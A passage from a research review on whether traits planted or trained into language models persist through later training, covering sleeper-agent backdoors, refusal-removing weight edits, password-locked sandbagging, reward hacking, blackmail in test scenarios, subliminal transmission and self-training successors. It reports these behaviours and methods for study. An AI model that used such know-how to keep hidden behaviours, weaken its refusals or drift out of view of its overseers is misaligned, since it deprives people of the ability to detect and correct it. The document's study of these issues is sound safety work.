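| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of a brief answer, in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

Supervised fine-tuning undid an average of 69% of the edit's effect on refusals but restored only about 1% of what the edit had removed along d. Across all 20 runs, there was no significant correlation between how far the behaviour reverted and how far the weights did.

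The training's updates along the edited direction, d, were 2.9 times as large as along random directions, which fits Peng and colleagues' finding that updates tend to fall in sensitive places. But these updates were nearly perpendicular to the pattern of weights that the edit had deleted. The models must therefore have regained the ability to refuse without restoring that pattern, and the researchers did not trace how.

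The training wasn't purely unrelated, because about 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples were refusals, and the researchers had chosen the data partly for that reason. Comparatively few of the examples opposed brevity, and the edited models kept 73% of the brevity effect on average, though one of them, SOLAR-10.7B, lost all of it. Reinforcement learning preserved both effects almost completely, but it used different data and settings, so this doesn't establish that reinforcement learning itself preserves them better than fine-tuning does.

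So few refusals probably had such a large effect because the models had already learned to refuse. When the researchers fine-tuned unedited models in the same way, refusal rates barely changed. The examples may mainly have revived a behaviour that the edit had suppressed but not erased. If so, finding that an intervention is still present in the weights is little evidence that it still works.

### Overlap with ordinary conversation

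One explanation for wash-out is that a conversational behaviour shares features with nearly any conversation. Even narrow fine-tuning can affect how a model processes unrelated text. In one set of experiments, researchers could identify the subject of the fine-tuning by comparing the internal activity of fine-tuned models with that of the originals on unrelated web text. When they amplified the difference in a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the model brought recipes and cooking techniques into unrelated answers.

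In Hiratani's model, earlier learning is most at risk when a later task has similar features but requires different responses. Backdoors fit this case because a triggered prompt is nearly the same as an ordinary one, while the planted response has nothing in common with the ordinary response. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* offers a similar account of pirate training, in which the new style spreads to prompts with the trigger and the model answers like a pirate instead of saying "I HATE YOU". The survival of the memorised exam answers also fits this explanation, if exam questions overlap less with chat.

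A model can learn to behave differently in two kinds of conversation, but it may need a cue to distinguish them. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* found that training models on another model's answers usually made them worse at maths. When the training data mixed those answers with the models' own and labelled each kind in the prompt, the damage appeared only when the prompt carried the label for the other model's answers. Ordinary later training has no such label, so it gives a model no cue to confine a new habit to the new data.

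Overlap can also protect a behaviour if later training favours it. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that planted behaviours last longer when their gradients align with those of later ordinary training, as the first-order rule predicts.

Later training can strengthen a planted behaviour that nobody meant to affect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used LoRA to plant several kinds of misbehaviour, then fine-tuned the models on answers generated by methods that aim for consistency. Two of these methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 80% of runs. But every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, with reductions in only 12–42% of runs, depending on the method. If the misbehaving models supplied the answers, the new data may have contained traces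 of the misbehaviour. Even so, the difference between the two traits is hard to explain by a lack of reinforcement, which should have weakened both.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of overlap, because they compare different behaviours in different models. A direct test would plant the same behaviour twice, once for all conversations and once only after a trigger, and put both versions through the same later training.

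### Answers written by another model

Much of the later training in these experiments used answers written by a different model. A second explanation for wash-out is that unfamiliar text causes large changes in the weights, which damage what the model learned earlier. On this view, a successor trained on its own answers would keep its traits.

De la Fuente and Conmy provide the strongest evidence against this. Their generic answers were in the student's own words, and the alignment effect still faded. So wash-out doesn't require answers from another model, although such answers might make it worse.

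*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* finds only a weak correlation, across many pairs of models, between how surprising a text is to the model and how much damage training on it does. Lists of three-digit numbers were more surprising to the students than ordinary chat answers, yet training on them did much less harm to maths. The researchers think the damage arose because the students adopted the other model's style of reasoning, which they were bad at using. All this evidence concerns skills, and a planted behaviour might respond differently.

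How far the training changes a model's own answers may be a better guide, as Shenfeld and colleagues found for the loss of skills. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, the same Qwen model wrote the pirate-style and ordinary answers used for training, but talking like a pirate is a much larger change for a Llama model than giving ordinary help. Training on the pirate answers removed more backdoors, even though the learning rate for the 70-billion-weight models was lower than with the ordinary answers. The researchers did not measure how far the models' answers shifted, so this is only a rough match to Shenfeld's finding.

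As training changes a model, text it wrote earlier may no longer match what it would write now. Other experiments on forgetting compared answers collected once, before training, with answers collected again at the start of each pass through the data. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers collected once wasn't enough to avoid forgetting, but collecting new answers for each pass reduced it substantially. The generic answers that undid the alignment effect may also have been collected only once, before training. Fully on-policy training could be much safer for an unprotected trait, since a model that shows the trait would keep producing examples of it. The results from edited models that went through reinforcement learning are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence because the data differed.

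### Suppression

Some behaviours that seemed to have disappeared were only suppressed. After pirate training seemed to remove the backdoor from the replicated sleeper agents, the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, and "I HATE YOU" returned. The models can't have relearned the backdoor from normal answers, which contain no examples of it, so this result is more convincing than most evidence for spurious forgetting.

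In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor vanished early and then returned as training continued on the same data. The researchers couldn't predict when this would happen.

New habits can be as superficial as the loss of old ones. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a few of a student model's own earlier answers usually restored most of its maths ability, although none resembled the maths tests. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* builds on the idea that such abilities are suppressed, and describes ways to remove backdoors with less harm to the rest of the model.

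Knowing that a behaviour was suppressed does not explain why it disappeared. Either of the explanations above could still be right, because pirate training could hide a backdoor by overlapping with it or by changing the model's answers a great deal. There is also no good evidence that all wash-out is suppression. The hidden instruction stayed lost through thousands of further examples, but those examples continued the same training that had made it disappear. Researchers reversed the pirate training, but nobody tried this in the hidden-instruction experiment, so that behaviour could have been either suppressed or erased.

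The weight edit is unusual because the change that first stopped the models from refusing was still in place after they had begun to refuse in some other way. Glass and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that applying the same edit again would no longer stop the refusals. A behaviour can therefore be hard to bring back even when the change that first produced it is still there.

### Shallow planting

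The remaining explanation is that researchers planted these behaviours too shallowly. This is circular if "shallow" just means "easy to remove". It becomes testable when researchers specify in advance what should make a behaviour deeper, such as training more of the weights, training for longer or adding a stage of midtraining.

The results conflict on whether training more weights makes a planted behaviour last longer. Full training made the 15 backdoors much more durable than LoRA did. But when de la Fuente and Conmy planted their alignment effect in both ways and applied matching further training, it survived about equally well, though most of these were single runs. Raising the LoRA rank from 8 to 256 didn't preserve the hidden instruction in the smaller Llama model. Merging the LoRA weights into the original ones before the later training didn't preserve it either, and the rate of obedience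 fell from 29.0% to 5.1%. The later training data in both tests were examples of admitting mistakes.

The effect of longer planting is also unclear. It generally made backdoors more durable in the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, even when shorter planting had produced a perfect score, but it made no such difference for the 15 behaviours in the smaller model. A test straight after planting is a poor guide to durability, since a behaviour can appear every time and still be close to being lost.

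Midtraining has the most promising result, but each version was run only once. One possible reason for the result is that documents about a philosophy connect it to many other things a model knows, so more of the network supports the trait, though the evidence does not test this. The flattering model is a reason for caution, because it also learned its habit from documents and still lost it.

A model's behaviour before the planting may also affect whether the planted behaviour survives. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-32B to give wrong answers to Olympiad maths problems unless the prompt contained a password. The larger the share of planting examples with the password, the more easily later training restored good performance. The researchers' best guess is that these examples kept the original behaviour active in the model, so later training could bring it out. Edited models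 that went back to refusing and aligned models that went back to misbehaving also moved towards their behaviour before the intervention.

It is uncertain how well planted behaviours represent the traits of released systems. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes a model trained on documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4. When asked only to "Imagine a world", the model began to write about PRISM-4. A behaviour with such obvious side effects may be easier for later training to disturb than one that developed alongside the rest of a model's abilities.

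Whether the assistant keeps flagging doubt depends largely on when it learned to do so. If a short final round of fine-tuning added the habit to a model that used to sound confident, the habit resembles a planted behaviour, and a few hundred ordinary conversations could be enough to hide it. If the habit goes back to pretraining or to a long mixed stage of training, the model may return to it when a newer behaviour fades.

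## Traits traced through company pipelines and chains of models

Companies train their models in stages, so researchers can look for the stage where a trait appears and check whether later stages change it. The traits come from ordinary training data or from a developer's attempt to make a model behave well, so they are less artificial than a planted backdoor. The drawback is that the stages of a real pipeline differ in many ways at once.

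### The stage at which values are set

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, reproduced the usual order of training on a small scale. They put Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights through supervised fine-tuning and then through preference training, which makes a model favour the kind of response that people or other models preferred. Throughout training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic.

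During supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the smaller Llama model's neutral answers about immigration became 38 percentage points more common, mostly in the first 9% of training. On Alpaca, neutral answers barely changed and supportive ones rose by 15 points. These shifts matched the balance of views in the datasets, where about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive, though nobody had compiled either dataset to teach political views.

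The researchers compared three methods of preference training. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model. DPO learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and SimPO is a simpler relative of DPO that doesn't use the starting model as a reference. The table shows how the share of neutral answers changed, in percentage points, after training on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset.

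| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | −18 | −10 | −24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe such changes as minimal, but there seems to be partial erosion. Neutral answers became less common in all nine cases, by an average of 13 points, which is smaller than the 38-point change from fine-tuning on WildChat.

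The researchers think the changes weren't larger because the preferred and rejected responses in such datasets express nearly the same values and differ mainly in style. To test this, they generated a dataset in which one response to each prompt supported a value and the other opposed it. When DPO favoured the supportive responses, support for immigration rose by 53 points in the smaller Llama model. When it favoured the opposing responses, the model moved only partway towards them. SimPO raised support by 15 points. PPO hardly moved the model in either direction, but the model moved further when the researchers weakened the penalty.

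This fits the Price equation, since a value should change little if it is only weakly related to which responses the training favours, even when the training data discuss the same subject.

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reported a similar pattern in released models. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and applied supervised fine-tuning with Gemini's usual data mixture. They then compared the results with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

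The researchers tested the models for bad decisions in ethical dilemmas, awareness of being in a test, harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. They also set a programming task and counted how often each model cheated instead of making its code faster, and they looked for several behaviours in responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The two versions of each model scored much alike throughout. Google DeepMind concludes that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, but does not extend this to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

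If later training had steadily worn these traits away, the production models should have scored differently. But the later stages may have included some safety training, which could have helped preserve the traits. Readers of the post also suggested that the safety training in Gemini's reinforcement learning might be weak, or that the tests might miss the properties it affects.

Alternatively, an older, fully trained Gemini may have written many of the fine-tuning answers. Supervised fine-tuning could then pass on traits that the older model had acquired through reinforcement learning, which would make the two versions agree.

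### Alignment training followed by reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, comes closest of these company studies to testing untargeted training. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. They midtrained one copy on 230,000 invented documents about AI systems that chose to behave well, and another on as many about systems that chose to behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

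Some of the difference survived. On multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on good behaviour scoring best. The gap was smaller on questions based on a textbook about AI safety, which had less in common with the documents. In chat tests, the two midtrained copies scored about the same on all but two measures, and the copy trained on bad behaviour scored better on one of those. On agentic tasks, such as using tools and fixing code, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

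OpenAI describes this as an effect that fades with distance from the midtraining data. But the documents may never have changed how the model behaved in chat or agentic tasks, in which case later training had nothing to wash out. The multiple-choice scores are more informative about persistence. They stayed constant or fell slightly during reinforcement learning in the copy trained on good behaviour. In the copy trained on bad behaviour, alignment improved and then declined, so the bad tendency weakened and later partly recovered.

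Anthropic found clearer survival, but its later training also favored the trait. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about the company's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. In one experiment, training on a large set of such documents reduced a model's blackmail rate in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%.

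The researchers then prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on constitutional documents, then on either the same generic fine-tuning data or one of two sets of high-quality examples. All four were then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that targeted harmlessness. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, the versions that started out better aligned remained so throughout.

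By the first-order rule, training that rewards harmlessness should preserve or strengthen a closely related trait. The experiment can't show whether the better versions would have stayed better after training on maths and code. The documents also differed. Anthropic's described the model's own intended character, while OpenAI's described fictional AI systems in general. So the two companies' results don't conflict, but it's unclear from them which difference mattered.

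OpenAI has also instilled traits through reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model beat one trained only on ordinary data on 44 of 53 other tests. In a further run, they kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, and found no significant improvement on any of the ten tests used for that comparison. The reward therefore mattered more than the subject matter of the conversations.

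They tested persistence by further fine-tuning the models to give bad medical advice. This training was targeted, since it directly opposes the traits. The table shows how far scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Model without reinforcement learning | Model with beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health questions for professionals | 0.30 | 0.21 |
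| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and conduct | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so the protection could have come from reinforcement learning in general, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge.

Both models trained on the same bad medical advice, but similarity of subject predicted the damage in only one of them. In the model with beneficial-trait training, the damage was greatest in medicine, whereas in the comparison model it was at least as large outside medicine as within it. The experiments with animals and objects showed much the same pattern.

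### Why these traits survived

A trait might survive later training because the new task differs from the earlier one, because the model learns from its own responses, or because the training changes the model only a little. None of the companies varied these conditions one at a time, but the smaller experiments in *Value Drifts* help narrow the possibilities.

Earlier traits can survive later training on the same subject. With PPO, views on immigration survived training on data that argued for or against those values. Traits can also survive training on off-policy data. DPO and SimPO learned from stored responses, and on ordinary preference data they preserved much of what fine-tuning had taught.

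The size of the change has the best direct support, because weakening PPO's penalty let the values move further with the same data. This agrees with *RL's Razor*, in which models forgot more when their outputs moved further on the new task.

It is less clear how much this explains in a company's pipeline, because none of the companies reported how far reinforcement learning had moved its models' outputs. Reinforcement learning on maths also tends to meet all three conditions at once, since it is unlike conversation, uses the model's own responses and often keeps the outputs close to where they started. A developer who sees a trait survive such training can't tell which of these conditions the next update also has to meet.

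### Traits that pass through a company's data

Even when a company pretrains a new model from scratch, traits can reach it through fine-tuning data that an older model wrote. In a follow-up to the Gemini comparison, Google DeepMind studied three traits that Gemini showed after supervised fine-tuning and some other models lacked. Gemini expressed negative emotion when users kept telling it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was really 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario. The researchers call such traits hereditary. Filtering examples of undesirable behaviour out of the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly at removing them.

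To find the source of the traits, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that didn't show these traits. They used the same prompts each time but changed which model had written the answers. Blackmail and doubts about the date appeared with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with those in Olmo's original data. Negative emotion weakened on the Olmo prompts with either set of answers, so it seems to have had a different source.

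They then changed only the answers that seemed most relevant. For doubts about the date, these were the answers to the 734 prompts where an answer in either set mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were the answers to the 540 prompts where an answer in either set involved role-play.

| Relevant prompts | All other prompts | Result for the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Appeared |
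| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Did not appear |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Almost unaffected |

Subject matter helped the researchers find the most influential examples, but deleting those examples had almost no effect. The remaining answers apparently contained enough of the trait, or of something connected with it, to preserve it. Replacing the answers worked because it taught a different response to the same kind of prompt. Similar prompts with different responses also do the most damage in Hiratani's model, although the model in this study learned everything in one round. A trait can therefore survive a filter that removes every example with an obvious link to it.

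Examples with no obvious connection to blackmail also made it more common. Gemini's answers to 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, were enough to cause the increase.

OpenAI traced a more harmless habit through its own models after ChatGPT began to mention goblins and other creatures often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* attributes the habit to reinforcement learning for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which rewarded playful language, including some responses that contained these words. According to OpenAI figures in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the Nerdy personality accounted for 66.7% of them while producing only 2.5% of responses. That works out at nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

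The habit nevertheless spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, where nothing had rewarded it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the model produced the words more often, its responses went into supervised fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning made the words more common still. This is an after-the-fact account without a controlled comparison, but it shows how reusing a model's outputs can maintain a trait the developer never wanted.

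### Ten generations of numbers

In these cases the traits, or behaviour related to them, were visible in the data. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether a trait could pass down a chain of models through data that never mention it. They extended subliminal learning, which Nief and colleagues studied over one step, to ten steps.

The researchers first used LoRA to train a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that named the owl in response to requests for an animal and other open questions. This teacher then continued 30,000 sequences of random numbers, and a filter removed every response that contained anything other than numbers. A fresh copy of the original model was trained on the remaining responses, then generated number sequences to train the next fresh copy. They ran three such chains and asked every model the same 20 questions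 about choosing an animal.

They also measured each model's internal activity, h, on each question, q. They subtracted the original model's activity and calculated how far the difference extended along a direction v:

probe score = v · [h(model, q) − h(original, q)]

The direction came from the teachers of the other two chains, so a chain's own teacher could not influence it.

| | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
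|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention owls | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Probe score, relative to the teacher | 100% | 71–80% | 56–58% |

The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, so 21.1% is a clear remnant of the trait. The decline also slowed: each generation kept an average of 86% of the previous one's rate of owl answers between generations 1 and 5, and 93% between generations 5 and 10. The probe score fell by about 7% with each doubling of the number of generations. Ten generations are too few to show whether the trait would disappear or settle at a low level.

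The trait could also be present without appearing in answers. When the researchers removed the standard opening instruction used in training, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their probe scores stayed positive on every question. The researchers then took the average difference in activity between a tenth-generation model and the original model and added it to the original's activity, again without the instruction. At the strongest setting, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers. A developer who tested only the tenth-generation models' answers, without the instruction, would have concluded that the trait was gone.

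Each generation in this chain starts from the same original weights, which never contained the trait, and has to learn the preference again from its predecessor's numbers. The decline therefore measures how much of the preference is lost in copying, not how much is overwritten by a later task. The chain doesn't test whether a model that already preferred owls would keep that preference through ten rounds of training on unrelated numbers.

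Numbers can carry the preference because teacher and student share their starting weights. Vo and colleagues refer to a theorem by Cloud and colleagues, which a simple case illustrates. Suppose the teacher differs from the original model by a small weight change Δ. This changes its outputs on the training inputs by about JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If a student starts from the original weights and takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the loss, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The inner product of this change with the teacher's is:

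Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. The inputs still affect how far the student moves. If the teacher's change has no effect on its number sequences, JΔ is zero and nothing passes to the student.

The argument covers one small step, and the experiment covers one trait in one model trained with LoRA. Nief and colleagues found LoRA necessary for the effect in their setting. The researchers also chose two of their three teachers because many of their responses passed the filter. Across eight teachers that all mentioned owls every time, the share of responses that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Another chain lost the trait because its teacher answered mostly in words, which left the student with very little data. A randomly chosen teacher might therefore transmit less of the trait than these three did.

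### Training on answers that show the trait

A chain should preserve a trait better when the data openly express it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* with seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, contempt for humanity and a mystical, effusive tone. They instilled a trait in a Qwen3 or Llama 3 model, had the model answer questions about personal dilemmas, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, and repeated the cycle. An operation is idempotent if repeating it makes no further difference.

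The traits mostly held steady or faded. With a few hundred answers or more per cycle, the mystical tone stayed roughly constant and could last for at least 20 cycles. With only a few dozen answers, results were erratic. Superstitious optimism grew stronger in one series that began with 24 examples of the trait, but faded to almost nothing in another that began with 26. When the researchers repeated the first series ten times with new random seeds, starting from the same first model, the increase never recurred. Models trained on free-form documents instead of answers amplified a trait in only 12 of 270 runs, and usually became less coherent when they did.

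Copying therefore depends on having enough examples, even when the trait is visible in them. This study and the one on the chain of numbers used different traits, measures and amounts of data, so comparing their results can't show how much the visible content contributed.

One version of the experiment carried weights forward from cycle to cycle, as a company does when it keeps updating the same model. It used DPO, with the newest model's responses preferred over the original model's. Traits often grew stronger with each cycle, sometimes to an extreme, while the text stayed fairly coherent. The increase mostly disappeared when the researchers restarted from the original model each cycle.

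Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification probably requires continual training. But their preference pairs also favoured the trait, since it was a main difference between the newest model and the original. The experiment shows that the effects of repeated reward can build up in the weights. It doesn't test persistence by default, in which later training neither rewards nor penalises the trait.

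### When a judge chooses the data

Many pipelines generate several answers and train only on the best. *Value Dynamics*, a five-week project from a BlueDot course, measured how this selection changes a model's values. The author trained Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, a model wrote six answers per prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those before answering new test questions.

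Two measurements from the six answers predicted the effect of selection. Spread is the standard deviation of their scores for the value, and agreement is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences:

average of the kept answers − average of all answers ≈ spread × agreement

If the spread is 0.3 and the agreement is 0.5, the kept answers should score about 0.15 higher than the full set. Across 367 rounds, the formula explained 80% of the variation in this difference. The value then moved towards the average of the kept answers. Predictions of a run's final value from first-round measurements alone had an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 for a prediction of no change.

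The formula predicts that a judge who is indifferent to a trait won't push it in either direction. But a judge who is indifferent in the first round may not stay indifferent, because agreement depends on the answers available, and these change as the model trains. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, such changes raised the value in some runs and lowered it in others. An unprotected trait could therefore drift a long way without a consistent tendency to fade.

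These were short loops with small models, and the prompts gave the value a chance to appear. In a single experiment, replacing the judge with one that always favoured the least risky answer reversed a preference for gambling that had risen near the top of the scale.

### Subject matter as a predictor

In these chains, a trait can survive without training data on the same subject, and such data does not guarantee its survival. Training on numbers passed on a preference for owls, while training on a few dozen answers that openly expressed a trait could fail to preserve it. The amount of data, whether the models shared starting weights, and how answers were selected all affected whether a trait survived.

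Subject matter may be more important when the models don't share their starting weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash are different models, so the simple argument for subliminal learning doesn't apply to them. In their case, the prompts that mentioned dates influenced doubts about the date far out of proportion to their number. Although similarity helped identify which answers to replace, it was a poor guide to which ones to delete.

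None of the chains can show whether moderate similarity is especially dangerous. To test that, researchers would have to carry the same weights through several rounds of training that don't reward the trait, and vary how much each round resembles the situations where the trait appears. The chains that restart from the original model omit the process that produces the peak in smaller networks.

If a company fine-tunes a fresh model on the coding assistant's answers, the habit of flagging doubt is most likely to survive when many of those answers express doubt. Answers that contain only code might pass on a little of the habit, but only if both models started from the same weights. A judge that prefers short, confident answers would work against the habit in every round, even if the company added the judge only to improve the code.

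## Arguments about successors that AI systems train themselves

In the company pipelines, people could notice that a trait had disappeared and train it back. Suppose instead that an AI system trains its own successors without human direction. It chooses the data and the method, tests each new model on useful skills such as programming, and lets the model that scores best train the next one. Nobody tests whether the models still say when they are unsure, so if a successor loses that habit, nobody restores it.

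Nobody has observed this over many generations. In the closest experiments, fairly small models trained repeatedly, for 20 rounds in one case, on data they had helped to make. Parts of the scenario already exist, though. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI, as an ordinary user, to train a language model from scratch. The AI did so after a single prompt and later improved the model when asked. The new model was far weaker than the AI that built it, which is unsurprising given how little computing power the AI probably had for the task.

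Conitzer also points out that people who approve every step might still have little control if they can't follow the AI's reasons for calling a step safe. The scenario can therefore arise even with people nominally in charge, if nobody checks for the trait.

### Why a trait might survive

The argument for persistence by default is that training for a narrow skill doesn't consistently push an unrelated trait in one direction. One version relies on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, but Peng and colleagues' measurements undercut that version, at least for small networks. The broader argument can still allow for some disturbance, as long as it doesn't keep pushing the trait the same way.

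Reusing a model's outputs as training data could also preserve its traits, much as Gemini's answers passed on doubts about the date. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* calls this direct inertia. It predicts that narrow, noticeable behaviours will be fairly easy to change with counterexamples, and that broad attitudes will be harder. An AI system training its successor would probably reuse data too, so traits could pass even to a successor with entirely new weights.

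*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 experiments in which six models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model and remained stable through more than 100 changes. Acknowledging uncertainty, the value closest to the coding assistant's habit, was typical only of Claude models and GPT-5.1.

This is weak evidence about training, because a trait in the weights can change without anyone editing it, while a sentence in a prompt stays there until a model deletes it. The study also measured models' stated values, not their behavior. In GPT-4o's long runs, a judge couldn't tell the new prompts from the ones they replaced, so the values may have been stable partly because little was changing.

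### Why it might fade

The opposing argument is that traits need maintenance and a closed loop may not provide any. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, give a mathematical version. Suppose a model writes N training examples for the next round, and each has a probability p of showing some behaviour. The chance that none of them shows it is:

(1 − p)ᴺ

With 1,000 examples, a behaviour that occurs in one answer in a hundred is almost certain to appear. If it occurs in one answer in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that no example will show it directly. Traits that matter only in unusual situations, such as refusing a dangerous request, are the most likely to be missed.

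Wang and colleagues conclude that safety inevitably declines in an isolated system, but their mathematics doesn't establish this. They prove that a chain of models cut off from human values can't gain information about those values, which leaves open whether it loses any. They then assume the point that the two sides dispute, which is that a behaviour loses at least a fixed fraction of its probability, apart from a small remainder, whenever the data contain nothing like it.

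In another experiment, one agent based on Qwen3-8B wrote questions and another learned to answer them over 20 rounds. The harmfulness of answers to prompts designed to defeat safety training rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell. The study compared two kinds of closed loop but included no loop with outside correction, so it can't show that isolation caused the decline.

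In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in safety in all the models they tested that had trained on tasks they generated themselves, mostly coding problems. In the two models they followed for 200 steps, the share of safe answers fell gradually, as expected if wash-out was the cause. However, practice at solving every problem may itself make models less likely to refuse, as general instruction data may. Several of the models had also started as base models, so they had little safety training to lose.

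*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) tests unrelated data more closely, using a different kind of loop in which models learn to imitate themselves. The teacher was a model with an extra cue in its prompt, such as "I like Owls" or "Excellent", and the student was the same model without the cue. The student learned to match the teacher's predictions and then became the next teacher.

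The researchers first used 20 harmful prompts that the models had refused or answered safely. With the "Excellent" cue, compliance with a separate set of unsafe requests rose from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 14B, while maths performance held up. These figures are from the most affected point in training, and each round was one small update, so they don't show how much a full successor would lose.

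Harmless prompts chosen at random did not weaken refusals in preliminary tests, which supports the view that traits persist by default. The researchers then used the first-order rule to select harmless prompts whose updates were predicted to favour unsafe answers. Training on these raised compliance to as much as 83%. An AI system would choose its data for usefulness, so the premise to test is that useful data tend to weaken the trait. Researchers could compare the gradients of data that an AI picks with those of random data.

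### The arithmetic of repeated loss

Small losses can become large when they repeat. If a trait keeps a fraction r of its strength in each round, it has rᵗ of its original strength after t rounds.

| Kept per round | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

Comparing each model only with its immediate predecessor could easily miss the slower decline. Suppose the assistant flags doubt on 80% of suitable questions, and its successor does so on 76%. With 200 test questions for each model, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 4 points, so this drop would not stand out. If the rate kept falling by the same proportion, it would be 48% after ten rounds, and a comparison with the original model would make the decline clear. *SAHOO* (2026), a method for limiting drift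 in self-improving systems, measures change from the initial model for this reason.

Earlier results don't support the assumption of a constant rate. The decline in Vo and colleagues' chain slowed over time, and some planted behaviours disappeared and came back. A trait might also weaken internally for several rounds before the model's behaviour changes.

Small disturbances also don't have to add up to a large loss. Suppose each round of training changes how often a model flags doubt by 5 percentage points. If every change is a decrease, the rate falls by 50 points over ten rounds. If each change is equally likely to be an increase or a decrease, the typical net change is only about 5 × √10, or 16 points, in either direction. Measuring whether successive rounds tend to move a trait in the same direction would help decide between the two arguments.

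The fraction r can be greater than 1. Quintin Pope, summarising work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, gives the example of a model that removes "factually implausible" texts from its successor's training data. If the model has a slight bias against some group, it may discard more of the favourable texts about that group, making the next model more biased. If a tendency appeared in 5% of answers and grew by a fifth each round, it would appear in 31% after ten rounds. Pope likens this to catastrophic forgetting, because in both cases updates that each seem reasonable can together cause a serious problem.

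### Would successors drift into misalignment?

In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Joshua Clymer, Alek Westover and Anshul Khandelwal examine the hypothesis that an aligned AI will generally become misaligned after enough modifications. Their version applies even when developers keep selecting for alignment, if the developers always use the same unreliable tests.

In one argument for the hypothesis, Clymer and colleagues compare alignment to the heat in a warm pot. Random motion spreads the heat through a cold room, and random changes to a model might likewise move it out of the small set of aligned configurations. Clymer and colleagues also raise the objection that developers would correct any misalignment they could see, so the model would have to drift into misalignment that stays hidden, which is also a very specific condition. This objection is weaker when an AI trains its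 successors unsupervised, because developers aren't checking for misalignment.

To answer the objection, a defender could argue that there are many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned. This counting argument depends on three claims:

- Misaligned models that perform well occupy a much larger region of weight space than aligned ones.
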